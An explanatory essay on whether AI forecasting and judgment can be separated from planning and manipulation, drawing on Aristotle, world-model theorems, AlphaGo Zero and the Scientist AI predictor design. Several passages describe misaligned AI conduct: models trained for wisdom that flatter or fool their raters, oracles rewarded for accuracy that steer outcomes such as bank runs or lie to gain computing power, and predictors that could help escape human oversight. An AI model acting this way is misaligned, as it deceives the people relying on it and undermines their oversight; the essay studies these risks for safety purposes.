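# Whether AI abilities that improve judgment can be separated from those that amplify power

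## The question and the terms it needs

People who worry about advanced AI often distinguish abilities that improve someone's judgment from abilities that increase their power. The first kind includes forecasting, ethical reasoning and working out an action's consequences, and the second includes planning, persuasion and outmaneuvering rivals. Some researchers hope to build AI systems that judge well without being good at scheming and manipulation. Others doubt this is possible because they think both kinds of ability depend on the same general competence.

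A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A foreign minister is negotiating with a rival government over a disputed border. She is considering four offers and asks an AI system how the rival will respond to each. The system answers that the rival will reject the first, read the second as a threat and move troops to the border, accept the third after some weeks of haggling, and take the fourth as a sign of goodwill and send its reserves home. The minister wants peace, so she rules out the second offer, which she had been leaning towards.

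Suppose instead that the minister wants to seize the border district by force. She asks exactly the same question and gets the same answer. This time the fourth offer interests her, because it would empty the barracks on the other side. The system hasn't lied or recommended anything, but she has learned which deception would work from a forecast that would have warned an honest minister.

### Why anyone wants to separate them

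Interest in AI that improves judgment comes largely from a worry that human understanding lags behind technological power. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that technology has for the first time given humanity the capacity to destroy itself, while humanity's wisdom "lags dangerously behind". He says humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, from Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for research, applies this worry to AI and asks what would make people's ability to understand and steer the world grow faster than their ability to accomplish things in it, and to destroy it. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden thinks that most of the risk of AI systems seizing control comes from avoidable mistakes. He argues that hardly anyone powerful wants that outcome, but many underestimate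 its likelihood. His own estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable beliefs about it.

Differential development is the strategy of deliberately advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) under the name "differential technological development". He reasoned that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. A government might promote vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons, so that the defenses exist before the attacks. Bostrom also counted intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth promoting, since smarter people and institutions could deal with many different threats. Applied to AI, the strategy would have developers advance forecasting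 and careful reasoning ahead of the abilities that make a system dangerous. The order may come to depend on who is willing to pay for computing power. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI systems take over research and development, anyone who devotes enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly.

### Abilities, dispositions and three senses of "separable"

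An ability improves judgment if it helps someone see what is true, likely or right, and it amplifies power if it helps them get what they want, whatever that is. Both definitions concern what an ability does for the person using it, so the same ability can meet both, as with the forecast about the four offers.

An ability is something a system can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. A locksmith can open a stranger's front door but normally doesn't. The minister's system might be able to draft a deceptive offer but refuse every request for one. It might also tend to deceive but do it badly. If it has never lied in testing, the ministry doesn't yet know whether the system lacks the skill or has it but doesn't use it.

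Training an ability can also shift a disposition. In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Chris Leong worries that tuning a language model hard for wisdom will produce one that "optimizes against us", because wisdom is very hard to grade. People disagree about what it is, and it can take many situations over a long time to show whether advice was wise. A model rewarded by human raters may therefore do better by flattering or fooling them. Leong prefers training models to imitate particular wise people, because developers can ask a living person whether they would ever have said what the model said. He also hopes for a "wisdom explosion", in which a system keeps improving its own wisdom. He calls his assessments hot takes, and he ran no experiment to test them.

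"Separable" can mean at least three things. Suppose the ministry tests thirty AI systems from different companies on forecasting how governments react and on writing misleading offers. Forecasting and deception are *separable in measurement* if the systems that score higher on forecasting do not reliably score higher on deception.

Two abilities are *separable in training* if developers can strengthen or remove one in a system without much changing the other. The ministry's engineers could test this by training one system on records of past negotiations until its forecasts improved, then checking whether it had also become better at making misleading offers.

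They are *separable in use* if one system has both abilities but people can arrange for it to use mainly one. The ministry might allow forecasting questions, block requests for drafts, and have a second official read the logs.

Any of these can hold while another fails. The best forecasters among the thirty may also be the best deceivers because richer companies put more data and computing power into everything. Forecasting and deception would then be inseparable in measurement, but that wouldn't show that practice at forecasting teaches deception, and the engineers might still manage to raise forecasting alone. Conversely, some companies may have trained deceptive writing out of their systems while others left it in. Scores across all thirty might then show no relation, even though further training on forecasts would also make every system better at deception. Officials who looked only at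 the test scores would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Similarly, it may be possible to separate the abilities in use but not in training, or in training but not in use. If forecasting and deceiving rely on the same machinery inside the system, engineers cannot remove one and keep the other, but officials can still decide which questions the system answers. Alternatively, engineers might build a system that forecasts superbly and cannot compose a misleading sentence, but the minister who wants the border district would need only its forecasts to pick the fourth offer herself.

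### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The idea that good judgment and cunning share a faculty is old. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the faculty of taking the steps that lead to a chosen goal and reaching it. He considers cleverness praiseworthy when the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. A few chapters earlier, he describes a clever but bad man who calculates correctly and achieves his goal, and in doing so brings a great evil on himself.

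Aristotle says practical wisdom "does not exist without" cleverness, but also requires a true view of the end to be pursued. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "the best thing is such and such", and he thinks only a good person sees that premise correctly, because wickedness leaves people mistaken about it. In his account, virtue sets the right goal and practical wisdom finds the means to it. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, or fully good without being practically wise. He compares a person with good natural impulses but no reason to guide them to a strong body that moves without sight and is liable to stumble badly.

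On Aristotle's account, wisdom includes the ability that cunning uses, so every wise person is clever, though not every clever person is wise. Anyone who built a wise advisor to his specification would have to make it clever too, and would then rely on its disposition toward good ends to keep that cleverness from serving bad ones.

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which commands what to do, from the lesser capacity of understanding, which deals with the same matters but "only judges". The minister's system makes forecasts but no recommendations, so it is closer to understanding. But Aristotle was writing about human character, and in these chapters he does not discuss a sound judge that has no ends of its own and informs a person whose ends are bad.

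*Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a team of psychologists and AI researchers, defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that cannot be solved with analytic techniques such as optimization. A problem may be intractable because values conflict and there is no common scale for weighing them, because nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, or because the situation is unlike anything in past experience. People handle such problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about how things will unfold, and formal procedures like risk scores. These strategies often conflict with one another, and they fail when circumstances change.

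People manage them through metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A person uses it to notice what information is missing, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense. In one of the team's examples, a world-class cardiologist recognizes that a junior colleague knows more about a patient's history and consults him. In an earlier preprint of the article, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) called this monitoring and control "the true business of wisdom".

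That definition does not require a good end. Another example is a political consultant who wants his candidate to win and imagines a defeat to work out what might cause it. Whether the candidate should win does not come up. The minister who means to seize the border district could be wise in the same sense if she asked how the forecast might be wrong and sought a second opinion before acting.

Johnson and colleagues focus on metacognition, but they note that most psychological models of wisdom also treat concern for others and the common good as central. They suggest that serving the common good may often be the most effective policy even for a selfish person, who has a reputation to keep and must deal with the same partners again. They also cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative, and speculate that wise AI might be too. But that evidence comes from humans,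 and an AI system may not face the same pressures of reputation and repeated dealing. Their open questions include whether people could subvert wise AI to malicious ends, and whether greater wisdom would make that problem better or worse.

The choice of definition therefore changes the question. Aristotle's wise person is good by definition. Developers can more readily train and test wisdom under the metacognitive definition, but they still have to find out whether goodness comes with it.

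### The claim and its denial

The strongest case for inseparability starts from what good judgment requires. Judging an action well requires predicting its consequences, including how other people will react. A system that can do this for every available action already holds the information a schemer needs. A person or a simple program could then compare the predictions with a goal and pick the action that fits it best. The same argument applies to persuasion and ethics. Explaining a truth to a particular listener requires understanding what that listener believes and finds convincing, which is just as useful to a liar. Moral reasoning requires foreseeing harm, and anyone who can foresee harm knows something about how to cause it. On this argument, whatever improves judgment must also increase power, in every system and under every training method, and only good dispositions or outside restrictions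 could keep that power in check.

If that is right, differential development cannot favor AI abilities that improve judgment over those that amplify power. A lab that improved forecasting would improve scheming just as much. Bostrom described developments that advance offense and defense equally as "neutral" from a security perspective, with an exception for work by countries one considers responsible. The important question would then be who holds the ability.

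Those who deny the claim can accept that judgment and power overlap, since a forecaster and a schemer both need an accurate picture of the world. They can still hold that the schemer needs much more: lasting goals, skill at composing lies and keeping them consistent, and the capacity to follow a plan for months while hiding it. If developers never train for these abilities, their systems may never acquire them at a dangerous level. On this view, the ratio between the two kinds of ability is what matters, and developers can change it without eliminating either kind.

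Finnveden, in the Forethought essay, would like three ratios to rise: AI's ability to persuade people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything; its usefulness for understanding and predicting the world relative to its usefulness for building new technology; and the knowledge developers can apply to their own goals relative to the knowledge AI systems can apply to theirs. He gives four reasons why understanding might advance separately from building. People who build technology usually get clearer feedback from experiments, can rely more on precise mathematical models, can divide the work into specialized parts, and have less political bias to correct for. Methods that help with building may therefore help less with understanding, and vice versa. He grants that all four reasons have exceptions.

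These reasons do not apply to the minister's case, however. Finnveden counts both geopolitical strategy and forecasting as understanding, so his distinction does not separate choosing the offer that will lull the rival from predicting the rival's response. In her case, the denial has to rest on the ratio between honest persuasion and persuasion of any kind. Finnveden sees an obstacle there, since measuring whether a system has persuaded someone is easier than measuring whether it has persuaded them of something true.

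## How predicting consequences becomes planning

The case for inseparability depends on the idea that anyone with good enough predictions can turn them into a plan. For a single decision, this takes very little. Suppose the foreign minister's system is a pure predictor: given an action, it returns the probability of an outcome, written P(outcome | action), and does nothing else. The minister wants the rival government to sign a border treaty, and her staff have thought of four ways to open the talks. They could set out their position candidly, offer a concession, threaten sanctions, or plant a false rumor that the rival's main ally is about to desert it. They ask the system two questions about each approach and get these answers (the numbers are invented):

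| Approach | Chance of a signed treaty | Chance of a treaty that lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| Candor | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Concession | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Threat | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| False rumor | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A programmer can turn this predictor into a planner with a list of actions and a loop that runs the predictor on each one. The program then picks the action a that maximizes P(signed treaty | a), the predicted probability of a signed treaty given that action. Here it picks the false rumor, though nobody trained the predictor to deceive. The predictor would work just as well in this role if its developers had trained it to have no goals, because the programmer supplies the goal.

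If the programmer changes the goal to a lasting treaty, the same loop picks candor. An honest minister can also read the table as a warning that aides whose careers depend on signatures will be tempted to start rumors, and that seven out of eight treaties won that way would collapse within five years. If she strikes out the rumor, the program picks the threat, and if she strikes that out too, it picks the concession.

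The loop needs to predict what would happen if the minister chose candor now. Ministers may tend to be candid when relations are already good, so a system that has only learned what usually accompanies candor could overestimate its benefits. But needing this kind of forecast doesn't separate planning from judgment, since a warning about the rumor is only useful to the minister if it also covers the effects of her own choice.

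Someone also has to think of the options. If nobody puts "plant a rumor" on the list, the program will never recommend it, however good its forecasts are. In this example, the minister's staff came up with the schemes, and the program only ranked them. A language model could write the list instead, but then the developers would have added a second ability to the predictor.

### What long-range planning requires

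It is less obvious whether a system could plan well without predicting. Conant and Ashby gave an early answer in 1970 with their "good regulator" theorem, usually summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this theorem would count a controller as a model even if it took the same action in every situation. They prove the stronger result that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

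The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states. Each action the agent can take in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A simple goal is to take a certain action now, or to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

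Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The goal depth n is the largest number of sequential subgoals for which the agent's competence is guaranteed. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance, for any goal up to that depth. If a perfect agent would complete a task half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 completes it at least 40 percent of the time.

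From the choices of such an agent, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P in its world, with an error no larger than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For an event with an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, the error bound at a goal depth of 51 is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11, so the estimate must lie between 0.39 and 0.61. At a depth of 201, the bound is √(0.5/160), or about 0.06, so quadrupling the length of the plans roughly halves the maximum error. Longer plans can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still gives the 0.11 bound at a depth of 401.

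The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.022, more than twice the probability. An agent can therefore be a capable planner and know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes. The outcome the minister most needs to foresee, an accidental war, may be one of them.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent must try the action 100 times, returning to s after each attempt. It can meet its goal by giving one signal and then getting at most k successes, or by giving a different signal and then getting more than k. Its first move shows which option it is pursuing. When k is low, a good agent chooses the second option. As the observer raises k, the agent switches to the first near the median number of successes. If the true probability is 0.55,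 it will switch at around k = 55. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. Each attempt involves two subgoals and the opening signal adds one more, so 100 attempts correspond to a goal depth of 201.

The proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small family of these bets, not at every conceivable goal. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents the theorem doesn't cover, because every one of them failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This is good evidence that the recovery method is robust, but not that agents develop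 world models unprompted, because the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it.

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which the paper calls "myopic". Such an agent can choose optimally without a world model. To pick the best opening for tomorrow's talks, it only has to know that the rumor works better than the alternatives. It would make the same choice if the four chances of a signature were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so an observer who sees only optimal choices can't rule out any probability between 0 and 1.

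A myopic agent may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. Power therefore doesn't always depend on prediction. A system could learn which message gets the most signatures from the public, and exploit that, without making any forecast that would help someone judge whether to send it.

### Chance, hidden information and partial knowledge

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The choices of an agent that randomizes still reveal the probabilities, provided its failure rate is below one half. Above that threshold, it could answer every either-or question by flipping a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. Randomizing makes the estimate less precise. For the even-chance event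 with a failure rate of 0.2, the new bound at depth 201 is about 0.09, compared with 0.06 for an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough for agents that don't randomize.

Surprisingly, the result for hidden information holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can wander such a world at random until it reaches the right state, so it only has to work out which bet to take at the start. Because the goals refer to the true states of the world, the agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal and know nothing about the underlying probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

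Richens and colleagues expected that an agent would need even more knowledge in more realistic worlds. Cifuentes's example shows that this depends on how the agent's goals are defined. A government that aims only to look successful in its own reports may need to understand less about its rival than one that aims for peace.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any non-optimal agent that acts only on its current state and goal, ignoring its history, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its implied estimate of the transition's probability must be close to the truth. When the failure rate is small, the bound on this estimate's error shrinks in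 proportion to 1/n, faster than in the original theorem. But the test requires already knowing the true probability, to compare with the agent's estimate.

Their example is a web task that depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An agent can misunderstand the rest of the website and still succeed. Similarly, someone planning the false rumor needs to know how the rival's cabinet reacts to leaks, but can be wrong about the rival's economy. Planning ability therefore guarantees accurate prediction only where the plans depend on it, and doesn't guarantee the broad view of consequences that people usually mean by good judgment.

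All these theorems leave out much of what makes the minister's problem hard. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent, and that the probabilities never change. In the proof, the agent repeats the same action dozens of times under identical conditions, but a government that has fallen for one false rumor will be suspicious of the next, and nobody can undo a war to try again. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out another assumption, that the agent receives an explicit label for its task or environment. Without that label, the agent has to infer its situation from experience and keep the relevant knowledge in memory.

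Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior contains a world model, in the sense that an observer could extract one, but they do not prove that the agent uses this model when planning.

Even with these limits, the theorems suggest an asymmetry. Long-range planning across many goals requires prediction, at least of the steps the plans rely on, but a predictor can't plan until someone adds search. A general long-range planner that could not forecast would therefore be close to impossible to build, while it is easy to imagine a forecaster that does not plan, such as the minister's predictor before anyone adds a search loop.

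If a capable planner contains a world model, people could extract that model and use it to check the planner's proposals. Richens and colleagues suggest doing this with agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. The same model would also help anyone plan for a different goal, because an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to find a good plan for any well-defined objective.

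### What search costs and adds

Searching the minister's table took four queries, but real plans have many steps, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with each step. If she has four options in each of ten rounds of talks, she has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of moves. If the rival can respond in three ways each time, the talks can unfold in about 62 billion ways. No ministry could check them all, so a planner needs a way to guess which ones are worth checking.

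Go has the same problem, and it allows an unusually clean measurement of what search adds. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the current player's chance of winning. The program combines this network with a tree search. In each simulation, the search follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, uses the network to evaluate that position, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. It favors moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After the simulations, the program generally plays the move it has explored most.

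Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the network with and without this search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. When the network played the move it rated highest, without search, it reached 3,055 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. With search, it reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the version with search would lose fewer than one game in 100,000.

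That improvement took five seconds of search per move on a single machine with four of Google's specialized AI chips. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that beat the European champion. With search, it was about 1,400 points stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In Go, search made the program much stronger while using little computation compared with the network's 40 days of training.

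The minister shouldn't expect an improvement on that scale. The rules of Go specify every legal move, its exact effect on the board, and who has won. In diplomacy, somebody has to think of the moves, and the predictor has to estimate their consequences, with errors that accumulate. If each forecast in a ten-step plan is right nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about a third of the time. Search can also make errors worse, because picking the highest number tends to favor actions that the predictor overrates. The rumor's lead over the threat is only 0.08, so an error of 0.11 could account for it.

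Search is therefore easy to add to a predictor, but its value depends on how accurate the predictor is over many steps. In one respect, this strengthens the case that the two kinds of ability can't be separated, because someone who improves the forecasts also improves every planner built on them, even if they never work on planning.

### Is wisdom intuition and planning search?

AlphaGo Zero's design suggests a way to separate the two kinds of ability. Perhaps wisdom is like the network, which has been trained on many games and can pick out a good move immediately, while planning is like the search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, describes this distinction in general terms. A direct optimizer chooses an action by evaluating specific courses of events when the problem arises, whereas an amortized optimizer has already done most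 of the computation by learning a mapping from problems to solutions. If wisdom is amortized and scheming is direct, developers might build the first without the second.

*Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, a prizewinner in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, accepts this picture of wisdom but draws the opposite conclusion about what to build. The competition defined wisdom as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The essay says this describes a logistics expert or a general, and instead defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". It compares wisdom to the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, and calls the tree search "smart" or "systematic".

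One objection to building wise AI is that intuitions are hard to check. People can easily report that someone seems suspicious, but they find it much harder to say why, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them. Early advanced AI systems may have better intuitions than humans without being reliable enough to trust blindly. One proposal is therefore to build a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, which works out the implications of widely shared moral intuitions in steps people can follow, rather than a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights may be excellent but whose reasoning is hard to verify. Humans would keep relying on their own moral intuitions, at least at first. One commenter applies the idea to language models and would improve their written reasoning, as long as it faithfully reflects how they reach their answers, before improving what they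 can do in a single pass through the network.

On this view, the ability that seems safer because it does not plan is harder to supervise. If the minister's system showed her the table, she could question each number and see what the system had optimized for, but she would have to take a bare recommendation of candor on faith.

The line between intuition and search is not entirely clear, because a system can develop intuition from search. AlphaGo Zero's network gets much of its intuition this way. During training, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and then adjusts the network to match the result. The network learns to choose similar moves without searching. If developers trained a system on the results of many searches for the most effective deception, it might likewise learn to find good deceptions without searching, and removing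 its search would not remove that ability.

Search also relies on intuition. AlphaGo Zero usually stops exploring a line of play long before the game would end and uses its network's estimate of who is winning. An inspector could follow every move in the search but would still have to trust those estimates. The minister's table has the same weakness, because it shows how the program compared the four approaches but not why the predictor gave candor a 0.55. Careful reasoning therefore makes part of a decision checkable, but the decision still depends on unexplained judgments.

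Other accounts of wisdom don't fit the division. Johnson and colleagues, for example, consider metacognition central to wisdom, and a system with very good intuitions but no sense of when to doubt them would lack it.

The objection about checking is also too strong as a general claim about intuition, because people can check a verdict against what happens without knowing the reasons for it. Silver and colleagues compared their network's estimates with the results of professional human games, without needing to explain how it reached them. The minister could similarly test her predictor on hundreds of past negotiations whose outcomes it had not seen. If treaties followed about 55 percent of the time when it gave a 55 percent chance, she would have some reason to trust its next forecast. A track record helps much less with rare disasters, or with moral questions that no later event settles,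 so for those she would need reasons she could examine.

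## Predictors trained to have no goals

If a predictor cannot plan until someone adds search, developers might be able to build one that forecasts very well but has no goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized researchers on AI risk for overlooking this kind of system, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An "oracle" is a similar idea, a system that only answers questions. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that competition would push users to let tools act on their own, because a system that acts on its own conclusions works faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step. He also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

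Gwern's argument is mostly about what people will do with an oracle. But an oracle may also start steering events on its own if its developers reward it for being right.

### How accuracy can reward steering

Suppose a banking regulator uses an AI system to publish a weekly forecast of the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. If depositors read that the chance is 10 percent, most of them stay calm, and the chance of a run really is 10 percent. If they read that it is 98 percent, they panic, and the chance really is 98 percent. Publishing either forecast makes it accurate, so the system could announce either one without lying. The same problem can arise whenever a forecast influences what it predicts.

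A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. The outcome counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and the score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast and the true chance are both p, the expected error is p(1 − p):

- For the 10 percent forecast, it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.
- For the 98 percent forecast, it is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

A lower expected error is better, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy prefers the forecast that causes the run. It needs no goal of harming the bank, because panic is more predictable than calm in this example. If the calm forecast were 1 percent, its expected error would be 0.0099, and the same forecaster would prefer that forecast, which keeps the bank open.

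The incentive is worse over longer periods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out that an oracle rewarded for its future accuracy could gain by lying now. The lie might persuade people to give it more computing power, or make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by removing people from it.

One remedy is to grade only the forecasts that nobody reads. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, called such a system a counterfactual oracle. The regulator could seal one forecast in twenty, chosen at random, and score the system only on those weeks. A sealed forecast can't frighten depositors, so the system gains nothing by steering them. But it would then learn to estimate the chance of a run when nobody sees the forecast, which might be 15 percent. That number could be badly wrong in the weeks when the regulator publishes it. Bengio, Cohen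 and colleagues (2025) suggested a similar method in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, in which the AI makes predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. People usually ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so answers about such a world may be least reliable when people use them to make important decisions.

The alternative is to put the forecast into the question. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system only on questions of the form "what would be the probability of a run if you were to output q?", for various q. The system might answer 10 percent for a published forecast of 10, 70 percent for a forecast of 40, and 98 percent for a forecast of 98. Each question has a single right answer, so the system has no choice to exploit. The paper acknowledges that getting accurate answers remains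 an open problem. In this example, the regulator publishes only one forecast a week and never sees what the others would have done.

Someone also has to decide which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the self-consistent forecast that is least committal about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50 percent, the rule picks 10 percent here and the bank survives. If the two self-consistent forecasts had been 2 percent and 90 percent, the rule would have picked 90 percent and caused the run. A rule based on consequences could avoid this by choosing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. This would also steer the outcome, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

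### Training the Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build a predictor without goals is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded. The 2025 proposal described using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help build more advanced AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design.

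Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into the range of actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Language models learn by continuing text that people wrote, and people write to persuade, flatter and deceive as well as to inform. Bengio and his coauthors think models pick up human drives this way, including self-preservation. They would therefore start by marking every record in the training data as either a fact or a claim, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website said the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even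 though the claim itself is false.

The marking also lets people choose whether to ask what is true or what someone would say. If the rival government has declared that it will never sign a treaty, the declaration is marked in the data as something the rival said. The minister can then ask in the factual form how likely the rival is to sign, and the system should not simply repeat what a diplomat would say.

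Few statements in politics and psychology are certain enough to mark as facts. So when the system explains why someone made a claim, training makes it estimate whether the claim is true, alongside other possible explanations such as the speaker's motives. Bengio expects the system to learn the factual form largely from mathematics and code and to extend it to less certain subjects. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the system would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what he wants from a system that doesn't know.

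The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. In principle, this means giving every possible causal theory of the world a starting weight, with simpler theories getting more, and then adjusting the weights by how well each theory explains the data. The probability of a statement is the weighted average of the probabilities the theories imply. Suppose two theories about the rival government remain, one with a weight of 0.7 that implies a 90 percent chance of a treaty, and one with a weight of 0.3 that implies a 20 percent chance. The posterior probability of a treaty is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The estimate may be bad, but it depends only on the data and the starting weights, not on what anyone will do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest in this sense.

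No computer can average over every theory, so a neural network approximates the result. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might be relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over them, so the Explainer's statements are allowed to be creative and even misleading.

Finally, the effects of the predictor's answers must not influence its training, a requirement LawZero calls consequence invariance. Developers fix the dataset in advance and score the predictor only against it. They must not favor one version over another because its answers led to better results, or even because its forecasts proved more accurate after release. They can add later events to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. A system trained this way could learn from past bank runs that alarming forecasts cause panic,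 but nothing in its training would reward it for issuing such a forecast.

The formal version relies on symmetry. If two futures were equally likely at the outset, training must not favor answers that help bring about one over the other. In one of the paper's examples, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn, and forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically must push the marker left at −3 exactly as hard as it pushes it right at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker toward +5 from both positions, because that would require pushing right at −3 as well. It could still steer the marker toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and his coauthors acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

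### From predictions to released answers

The trained predictor only assigns probabilities. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, sends it questions and controls whether its answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

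If telling the minister about the fourth offer would raise the chance of war from 1 percent to 3 percent, the log-odds would rise by 1.12, from −4.60 to −3.48, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it will, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

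This test assumes that giving no forecast is safe, but a regulator who publishes a forecast every week might start a bank run by skipping one. The formal paper leaves such cases for separate analysis.

Any agency is supposed to be in the scaffold. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even the decision to release or withhold an answer is "an agentic choice", though its only goal is to avoid danger. Developers can read the code that makes this choice, which they can't do with a goal hidden in a network's weights.

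### What the safety bound says

Training might go wrong on the way to the honest target, producing a predictor that underestimates harm in just the cases where this lets something terrible happen. Bengio and his coauthors prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of a dangerous predictor starts with a chosen harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering any question. If a vast number of untrained, randomly initialized networks were sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the honest target, R would be the highest share of dangerous networks in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within any band.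 If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion at every stage of training.

The proof is only a few lines long, and the paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once its main requirement holds. The important question is whether R and C are actually small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. One example in the paper is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 risky replies for each user, or 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

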